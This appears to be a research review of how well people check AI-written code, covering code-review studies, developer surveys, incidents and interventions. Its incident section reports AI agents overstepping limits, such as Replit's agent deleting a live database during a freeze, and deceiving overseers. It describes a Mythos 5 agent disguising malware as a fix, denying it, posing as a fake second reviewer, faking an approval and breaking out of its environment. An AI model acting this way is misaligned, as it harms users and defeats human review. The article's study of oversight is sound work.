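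The data also come from different periods and settings. The Python sample ends in November 2025, while the company's records run to April 2026 and cover newer models. An open-source maintainer can refuse a stranger's huge pull request, but an employee may find it harder to refuse one from a colleague who is trying to meet a company target.

None of these studies measures how the catch rate varies with the size of an AI-written change. A team that limits agents to 400 lines is applying a rule drawn from people who reviewed one another's code in 2006. The right limit for agents could be higher if they spread the same logic over more lines, because people can then read each line faster. He and colleagues suggest that agents may write wordier code, because lines per pull request rose at the company while the number of files didn't. The right limit could also be lower, because an agent may write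 tidy code that passes every test but contains a flaw that takes a long time to notice.

### Code outside the change

A limit on changed lines also doesn't account for code outside the pull request that a reviewer needs to know. For example, an agent might write a new function to send the shop's password-reset email when the shop already has one that handles emails that fail to send. A reviewer could read every changed line slowly and still miss the duplicate.

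*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, a study from October 2026, measures how often reviewers point to such code. It covers 92,042 comments on specific lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program checked each comment for the name of a file, function or other item that already existed elsewhere in the repository, and found one in 6.5% of comments. In one case, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer recommended highlighting a different function, in a file the agent hadn't touched.

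Such comments were more common in larger repositories. The odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high (plausible range 1.15 to 1.59) when a repository had ten times as many code files, which would raise the share from 6.5% to about 8.6%. Names also match by accident more often in larger repositories, but the study estimated how often and found that accidental matches didn't explain the increase. Most of the increase seems to occur between small repositories (under 300 code files) and medium-sized ones (up to 3,000). Among larger repositories, the estimates are too imprecise to show a trend.

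The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people in 1,845 of the same repositories, so agents don't seem to create a special need for this knowledge. But reviewers have to apply it more often when there is more code to review. The study can't show how often reviewers should have pointed to existing code but didn't. The program also misses many references, so the real share is probably higher than 6.5%.

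Knowing the code may matter as much as reading it slowly. The same paper cites Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016), who found more defects after release in parts of a program where more of the reviewers lacked experience with that code.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Limiting the size of each change may not be enough. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median pull request was 61 lines, far below 200, and would take only about nine minutes to read at 400 lines an hour, but the total amount of code was the problem.

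He and colleagues measured output for the 564 of 802 developers who were active in at least three months. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The study's main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output about 1.46-fold and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase.

Developers made larger pull requests, although they could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller ones, which would have made each easier to review. The average share of a developer's pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the share with at least 500 lines rose from 10% to 14%. The average number of changed lines per developer rose from 5,246 to 12,505 a month, with the very largest pull requests capped in the calculation.

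At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 13 hours (less than two working days) to read the average developer's monthly output in early 2025, and 31 hours (about four days) in April 2026. Since the number of reviewers grew about as fast as the number of developers, the reading per reviewer also rose about 2.4-fold, somewhat more than the doubling in pull requests. These figures include deleted lines and probably some generated code, which take less time to read.

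The company didn't make time for all this reading and relied increasingly on AI reviewers instead. Among the pull requests that still got a detailed human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase in output. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell as more changes skipped detailed review.

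AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision than pull requests without the label that were of similar size and by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so extra repairs don't seem to explain the delay. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand the code or put it off until they had time.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

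Despite the thinner human review, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but this means the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of their agents' attempts.

The revert figures somewhat support the view that quality held. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Changes also became larger, so even a constant number of reverts per change would mean fewer reverts per line.

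But developers usually revert a change because it has broken something obvious. Defects that take longer to appear can become more common without affecting the revert rate, partly because the company was growing so fast. If its 3.1-fold increase in pull requests came at a steady pace, output rose by about 65% every six months. Suppose the company merges 1,000 changes in January and 1,650 in July, and 1% of January's changes contain a defect that takes six months to appear. Ten cases then appear in July, equal to 0.6% of that month's merges. The real defect rate could rise from 1% to 1.65%, and the July figure would still be only 1%. He and colleagues acknowledge that growth dilutes the revert rate.

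They list among their quality results that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. Judging the quality of AI-labelled changes requires knowing how often they were reverted, but this figure measures how often they revert other changes.

The figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which made fixes easier to identify.

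Their check for fixes soon after a merge is inconclusive. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of merges, whether or not the fix was related to the merged change, so a small increase in faulty changes would be hard to detect. The check also doesn't count a fix by a colleague or one made three months later.

The flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence that obvious failures didn't surge, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that careful human review had become unnecessary. A fairer test would compare changes of the same age, for instance by counting how many changes merged in January 2025 and in January 2026 needed a repair within six months.

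## Surveys: what developers say they check

Surveys ask developers directly whether they read code changes and, if not, why. Company records can't show this, even when they show that nobody commented on a change. Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and most of the sponsors sell tools for checking code.

### How many developers say they check

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar, which sells software that scans code for faults, reports that 96% of them don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

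Both figures are based on counting only "completely agree" as a yes. On a five-point scale, 48% of people completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", another 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed. A developer who reads every change to login code but not to a throwaway script might choose "somewhat agree". The 96% is everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust AI code, so it includes people who somewhat trust it.

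In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI code takes more effort to review, and 27% said it takes less. They weren't giving a reason for skipping the review. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* claimed in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI code, and that 38% say it's because checking takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. Sonar's results don't support either claim.

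LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, found a much higher rate of checking. In its survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey.

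| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Completely agree that they always check before committing | 48% |
| Sonar | Completely or somewhat agree | 75% |
| Cloudsmith, cited by ITPro | Actively review code before deployment | 67% |
| LeadDev, reported by Kerner | Developers manually review most or all AI code before merging | 82% |

All of these could be true of the same team, because a developer may commit code without reading it and a colleague may review it before the merge. "Review" can also mean less than reading every line. In a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, most teams said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line (Help Net Security, *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, 2026).

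Nearly half of LeadDev's respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. If the same people answered this question and the one about developers' reviews, at least 29% work where agents review their own code and developers also review most of it.

Sonar also asked whether AI had changed how people approach code quality. About 36% said they had become more rigorous in their reviews and 12% less rigorous. For security, the figures were 37% and 7%. Most of the others saw no significant change or were still working out what to do. The figures for less rigor may be too low, since few people may want to admit to growing careless.

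### Approving code without fully understanding it

In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone reviewing the shop's password reset this way would know that it emails a link but might not notice how it generates the token.

Sixty-seven percent said pull requests had grown, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Perhaps most worrying, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Without that knowledge, reviewers can't match their effort to the risk.

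*81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) is a press release from TestMu AI, which sells testing tools. It doesn't give the number of respondents. The 81% covers AI-written "code or tests" and seems to include any team that has ever merged some it didn't fully understand. Far fewer teams regularly merge AI output they don't understand. The share is 29% among teams that use one AI model to grade another's work and 15% among other teams, so the overall share must be between the two.

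Developers also merge human-written code they don't fully understand, and the 81% has no equivalent figure for human-written code. LeadDev did ask developers to compare the two, and only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The 26% again includes only those who chose the strongest answer.

### Trust in the larger surveys

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey drew 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between June and August, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. In principle, this is close to calibrated trust, but the answers don't show how often people verify the work.

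Stack Overflow's chief executive calls developers' scepticism "a critical safeguard" in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, but scepticism protects code only if it leads someone to check it. Stack Overflow may have reasons to stress the limits of AI, because it runs a site where programmers answer one another's questions, though it doesn't depend on selling review tools. Its survey respondents are volunteers, recruited largely through its own site, blog and mailing list, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

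Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust was falling while use rose. But Checksum (2026), a testing company, found that 78% of 105 engineering leaders trusted AI code more than they had a year earlier. The results may differ because newer models are better, or because leaders are more optimistic than the developers who work with the code.

The latest survey from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. About 30% reported little or no trust in AI-generated code, according to TechnBrains' *8 Best AI Code Review Tools for 2026*. This is far below Sonar's 96%, but both figures can be right because only Sonar's counts people with moderate trust as distrustful.

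DORA also linked AI adoption to higher output and less stable delivery, as Sev (2026) notes in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*. Weaker checking could explain the instability, but so could larger changes or more frequent releases.

### Self-reports and sponsors

Even people who answer honestly may describe their habits as better than they are. In the security experiments, developers were often confident in code that was insecure. A developer may therefore report checking everything while missing most of the defects.

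Managers may know even less about how closely others review code. Checksum surveyed only leaders, and 15% of Sonar's respondents manage developers without writing code themselves. Most organisations also have no record to check these impressions against. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production.

Sonar, CodeRabbit, TestMu AI and Checksum all benefit if readers conclude that people can't keep up with AI code. The survey answers may be accurate, but sponsors can choose the questions and the headlines. Sonar's report ends with a chapter promoting its own product, SonarQube, whose users report better results with AI than non-users do. Companies that buy SonarQube may also have more careful developers or better tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the product helped.

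Surveys by companies with different interests support the claim that reviewing takes more time. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, and 58% said they need to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output, according to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### Why distrusted code still gets through

In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI code and 52% didn't completely agree that they always check it, so at least 48% were in both groups.

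Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon offer the most detailed explanation of how this can happen. They couldn't tell from their counts of GitHub reviews why review was changing, so they turned to what practitioners write about it. They sampled 1,837 Reddit discussions and 1,263 web articles from 2025 and 2026. AI models labelled the relevant passages from three viewpoints: neutral, critical of AI's effect on review, and appreciative of it. The researchers then built a theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

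The paper describes its theory as a proposal that still needs testing. The theory is based on people's writing, including opinions, sales material and accounts written after something went wrong. Some of these documents may be AI-written.

The theory starts with the time and effort that checking takes. Agents produce code faster than a team can add reviewers, so people either read each change less closely or spend more of their week on review. Many find long stretches of review draining, which makes them less willing to do it well. Distrust adds to the work, because a sceptical reviewer reads more closely and takes longer. A team that distrusts the code may therefore spend so long on some changes that it has to skim others.

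Deadlines make it harder to find that time. LeadDev's *Why untested AI-generated code is a crisis waiting to happen* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,700 leaders in software operations and quality assurance by Tricentis, which sells testing software. To meet deadlines, nearly two thirds of teams released code without fully testing it. The figure covers testing rather than reading, and includes code not written by AI, but it suggests that teams knowingly cut checks when time is short. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that companies often introduce AI after layoffs and expect the remaining staff to do more.

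Responsibility can also be unclear. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Help Net Security's *When AI writes code, humans clean up the mess* (2025) reports on an Aikido Security survey of 450 professionals. Over half said they would blame the security team for a problem with AI code, while many would blame the developers who had produced or merged it.

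As in the reading-time model, people have less reason to read code closely if they expect someone else to be held responsible for a failure, even if they know the code is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues likewise propose that people review more carefully when the team holds them rather than the AI tool responsible for the result.

The code may also look too good to raise suspicion. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. A developer who believes this can still see nothing wrong with a particular change. The function that creates the reset token may have a clear name, a helpful comment and a passing test, yet use a predictable random-number generator. Agarwal and colleagues propose that polished code makes reviewers read less closely, while seeing an agent's answers vary between runs makes them suspicious again. Similarly, people in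 the flight simulations noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing.

Even a careful reviewer may struggle to judge code without knowing why it was written that way. A reviewer can ask a colleague to explain their code, but according to the theory, often no person has worked out the reasons behind an agent's code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them. This may explain some of the 58% who understand the intent but not the details. The problem should be smaller when the reviewer assigned the task, since they at least know what the code is meant to achieve.

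### How shallow review could weaken reviewers

In the theory, shallow review also leaves people less able to review later. Suppose a developer at the shop skims the password reset and approves it. They miss a chance to practise spotting subtle errors, and they don't learn where the shop stores its tokens or when they expire. Months later, an agent changes how customers log in, and the change leaves old reset links valid. With less skill and less knowledge of the code, the developer would need longer than before to review the change properly, so they are more tempted to skim again.

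Agarwal and colleagues call the missing knowledge comprehension debt, and think it can grow even when people pay close attention. A reviewer who concentrates on the overall design and leaves the individual lines to an AI reviewer may never learn how the code works. Writing less code could also make people worse at reviewing it, because they learn to recognise mistakes partly by programming. But someone who studies many AI-written changes closely gets a lot of practice at finding their flaws.

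Nobody has tested the loop by measuring how often the same reviewers catch errors over time, and surveys provide only indirect evidence. In JetBrains' survey, 46% of developers felt less ownership of their code. In Sonar's survey, 56% of developers with up to ten years' experience were very or extremely concerned that over-reliance on AI would reduce understanding of the codebase, but 62% of the same group said AI had given them more time to improve their skills.

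A survey by the company Flux also gives a reason to doubt that using AI deprives junior developers of opportunities to learn. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) reports that just over 40% of organisations said their juniors were losing such opportunities, and the share was about the same whether a few teams used AI or all of them did. If AI caused the loss, we would expect the share to be higher where more teams use it, although a few heavy users might be enough to affect the juniors in any company.

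### Experienced developers who keep control

In interviews, experienced users often describe working more deliberately. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* describes developers who moved from scepticism and occasional use to a stage GitHub calls "strategist", in which they plan the work, direct the AI and verify the results. The engineers interviewed for Atlassian's *How AI is changing developer workflows* use agents for most of their implementation work, but write the instructions and review the output themselves. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approves every line.

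These accounts show that developers can use agents heavily and still keep control, but they don't show how common this is. GitHub and Atlassian both sell tools to developers and have an interest in portraying expert users as firmly in charge. By contrast, the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to clicking through familiar prompts.

Developers may also mean different things by "control". Claude Code's most experienced users often let the agent run without approving individual actions. A developer who plans carefully and reads the finished code could truthfully claim to be in control without approving any of the commands in between.

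Experience also seems to change how developers see the risk. In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers with at least 20 years' experience agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 66% of those with ten years or less. The more experienced group was also less likely to say that AI code takes more effort to review than human-written code (29% against 40%). Sonar suggests that they may choose more suitable tasks for AI or believe they can catch its mistakes. If they are wrong about the second, they would be the least likely to notice. The survey didn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

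## Incident reports: what human checking did when something went wrong

When an AI agent does damage, sometimes a person saw the harmful change or command and let it through (a failed check), and sometimes the agent could act without anyone looking first (a missing check). A company can respond to a failed check by making changes easier to judge or giving reviewers more time, but these measures don't help if nobody reviews the agent's actions beforehand.

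In several of the best-known incidents, there was no human check, though news coverage tends to treat such incidents as proof that people are careless with AI.

### The instruction Replit's agent ignored

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If the agent had followed this instruction, he would have seen the proposed deletion and could have refused it.

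Lemkin therefore thought he had a check, but his instruction was only text in a conversation and, unlike a permission prompt, evidently didn't force the agent to wait for his answer. More careful reading wouldn't have saved the database, because the agent never showed Lemkin the change.

Lemkin did catch the agent's next mistake, which was telling him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data manually, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes documentation saying that a rollback also covers database changes, so he could have looked this up. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

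The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. The statement is poor evidence of why it deleted the database, because the agent had just given a wrong account of the rollback and its explanation of the deletion may also be wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and didn't blame Lemkin. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and Masad announced better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Tom's Hardware, he also promised that a code freeze would hold in future. Separating the databases protects customers' data even if a developer approves a command without reading it, because an agent that deletes everything in a test copy leaves the live database intact.

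### Amazon's cloud outage and the missing second approval

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon cloud service was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had chosen to delete the system and rebuild it.

This could have been stopped if Kiro had asked the engineer for permission or a colleague had reviewed the change. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* says Amazon normally requires a second person's approval but didn't in this case or in another outage involving AI tools. According to The Decoder, Amazon made such reviews mandatory only afterwards.

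It is less clear whether the engineer saw a permission prompt. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions determine what the account can do, not whether Kiro asks before acting. The engineer may have approved a prompt without realising how much the account could delete, which would be a failed check, or may never have seen one. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that there was no prompt or that nobody read it.

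Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

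Amazon may be right about the role, but its explanation doesn't contradict the report that nobody else had to approve this change. Excessive permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, which is one reason to have a colleague review a change before it goes live.

### The engineer who followed an agent's advice

Several outages at Amazon's retail business are closer to an example of a failed check. In one week of March 2026, its shopping site had several serious outages, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note also named new uses of AI, for which safeguards weren't fully established, as a contributing factor.

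Amazon gave a narrower account, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, not faulty AI-written code. According to a blog post by the company SmarterX, the engineer asked an AI agent how to fix a system problem, the agent relied on an outdated internal wiki page, and the engineer set off a chain of failures by following the agent's instructions.

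Here the engineer saw the agent's output before anything happened and could have rejected it. This looks like automation bias, but it matters whether the engineer could see where the advice came from. If the agent named the page and its date, the engineer missed a warning, but if it gave only a list of steps, even a careful engineer might have found nothing wrong.

In an email described by Tom's Hardware, Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly responded to the outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes before they go live. Amazon said the meeting where staff discussed the outages was a regular weekly one.

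A second approval would have provided the check that was missing in the December outage. It might have helped less in this one, because an engineer who asks an agent for advice and then types the commands might not consider the change AI-assisted. A senior engineer might also consult the same outdated page.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, had a database that anyone could read and change without logging in. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the whole database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the database contained 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

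Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that he didn't write a single line of the code. That doesn't prove nobody read it, but according to CPO Magazine, Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes while browsing as ordinary users, so most likely nobody had done a basic security check before launch. Moltbook's team secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

Reading the code might not have been the best way to find this flaw, because missing access rules, like a missing expiry check, are easy to overlook. Trying to open the database as a stranger would have exposed the problem immediately, even to someone who couldn't read the code.

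### The malicious pull request that a student caught

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and turned off some of the models' safety filters. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, concluded that it could solve the exercise by infecting myNetwork, a real open-source network-scanning program unrelated to the test.

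The agent opened a pull request that it described as a crash fix but that contained code for installing malware. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" it. That is true, but someone other than the maintainer was the first person known to have raised the alarm.

Reuters (2026) identified the person who noticed the malicious code as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. After more than 20 rejected internship applications, he was looking for projects to contribute to in order to improve his résumé. He posted a warning about the code on the project's page.

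The agent replied that the code was harmless. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also altered the pull request and claimed to have left the suspicious part in by accident after private testing. Then it posted from a second account, posing as a German engineer who had reviewed the code independently. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the two accounts wouldn't look coordinated.

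The maintainer thus saw one warning from a stranger and two confident denials, and following the majority would have meant merging the malware. The agent was also emailing the maintainer under false names and had left a fake message saying the pull request was already approved.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was "wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and concluded he had been right. The maintainer then closed the pull request "for security reasons".

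The isolation mattered because, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison, the agent briefly gained access to the environment where its code was running. If Demir had tested the code on his everyday computer, he could have given the agent access to his files.

Human review worked in this case, but it depended on luck. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so nobody outside the project knows whether the maintainer would have found the malware without Demir's warning. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

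Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters but later published its own analysis. The evaluation organisation METR is due to conduct an independent review, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulated replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued the attack even when a summary of its earlier work told it not to. Lemkin's written instruction didn't reliably stop Replit's agent either.

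Maintainers can also come under pressure after rejecting code. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an agent that publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent later apologised. Such attacks could tempt volunteers to approve changes they have doubts about.

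### Bun: a million new lines in 11 days

Sometimes a code change is too large for a person to read in full, however careful they are. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the pull request added just over a million lines. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the peak.

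One person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read the new code. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 195 such readers to keep up.

Sumner therefore checked the process that produced the code. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For every change, two other copies of Claude had to look for reasons the code was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that had written it.

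While the agents worked, Sumner read their output for problems. At one point, they were making the program compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. A correction like this can prevent the same mistake in thousands of places he would never have read.

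The main safeguard was Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after confirming that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped any. He also read "a lot" of the new code next to the old, but doesn't say how much.

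By July, Bun's team knew of 19 new bugs that the translation had introduced, and had fixed all of them. Two of these bugs show how differently errors can escape:

- **A line that looked right.** One line of the old code both checked a condition and updated a list. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the update disappeared with it. The program still worked in the builds that developers use for debugging. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference.
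- **A forgotten placeholder.** Claude had used 64 for a setting that should have been 2,048, so Bun could handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. A comment next to the number said that it was a temporary stand-in, so a person who reached that line might well have noticed.

Nineteen bugs in a million lines is few, but the count includes only bugs found within two months of the merge. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used. Willison found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code was running the new version. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had put it into wide use, but doesn't show how many bugs remain.

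The translation was also unusually easy to check without reading every line. Gergely argues in the software engineering newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The old program also helped, because it already showed what the new one should do. The shop's password reset has no older version to compare with, and tests that the agent writes for it may have the same gaps as the code.

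### Why incidents can't give a catch rate

These cases don't show that people usually fail, or that they usually succeed when they have the chance to check. Successful checks rarely become news. Demir's check is public only because AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, investigated and published the result. If a criminal had run the same agent, the only trace might have been a closed pull request on a little-known project.

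Even a large collection of incidents would have this problem. Suppose agents submit 1,000 malicious changes and reviewers stop 900. If one in ten of the successful attacks reaches the news, but only one in 1,000 of the stopped ones does, readers hear of ten attacks that got through and about one that was stopped. They might think that reviewers stop 9% of attacks, when the true figure is 90%.

The number of incidents also rises as more people use agents, even if nobody becomes less careful. Calculating the incident rate requires records of many sessions, including those without incidents.

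Incident reports can also mislead about the cause. Amazon makes Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the user. Gizmodo agreed with Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but objected that an AI agent had made this one. The critics may have motives too. Gizmodo notes that some Amazon engineers would rather use rival tools than Kiro, and their frustration could affect what employees tell reporters. Wiz sells protection against the kind of flaw it found in Moltbook.

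"User error" is too vague an explanation to show whether a human check failed or never happened. The engineer may have read the command and approved it, approved it unread, or given the agent so much access days earlier that no approval request ever appeared. Investigators can tell which happened only if they know what was on the engineer's screen and whether the agent would have waited for an answer.

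## Measures meant to restore scrutiny, and how they performed

To catch more errors in review, a team can try to make people check more carefully, or let software do some of the checking. Researchers have tested both approaches, though often on tasks unlike code review. Other suggestions, such as rotating reviewers, have not yet been tested.

### Reminders and warnings

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. Three of the four groups used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that attackers can crack quickly. The researchers tried security reminders, warnings about the AI's insecure suggestions, and published guidelines on password storage. These measures made developers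 more aware of security, but 32% of those who learned that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted a weak one, wrongly believing it was secure.

The 32% doesn't show how much the warnings helped, because that depends on how many developers would have accepted the code without a warning. The warnings were also always right, because the researchers had planted the flaw. A real warning system makes mistakes, and when defects are rare, most of its warnings may be false alarms. Developers may then learn to ignore its warnings.

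*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction to make sure code stored passwords securely. The researchers hired 80 freelancers to write the registration code for a website and gave half of them the instruction. They told half of each group to use an AI tool. They scored the code's security from 0 to 7, with 6 as the industry standard. Anyone whose code stored readable passwords then received a reminder and could revise it.

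| Instructions at the start | First submissions with readable passwords | Average score at first | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(The paper's text gives seven for the last group, but its results for individual participants show six.)

The instruction clearly improved the code, whether or not people were asked to use AI. The later reminder also helped. Of the 41 people who received it, 35 revised their code. The other six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and thought the passwords were already safe. After the reminder, 19 of the 41 met the industry standard.

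An instruction like this takes almost no effort to give, but it worked on a weakness that the researchers had named. The developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues knew that their code's security would be judged, and they still all left out the certificate check. A reminder about passwords probably wouldn't lead the shop's developer to notice a guessable reset token. The later reminder also depended on somebody first inspecting the code and seeing that the passwords were readable.

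A smaller experiment in the same paper, with 21 students, shows why the wording of a task matters. ChatGPT recommended a safe way to store passwords to a student who hadn't been asked to consider security, and the student copied its other suggestions but left that one out. Two students who had been told to store passwords securely couldn't install the safer library, so they asked ChatGPT for a method that didn't need a library, and it gave them less secure code.

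### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

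Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. The forcing designs made participants click to see it, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two designs. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient to replace, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
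|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers. The effect size, which divides the difference by the typical variation in the results, was 0.66, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The designs also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but that effect was smaller, at 0.36. People still did much better on these meals without AI.

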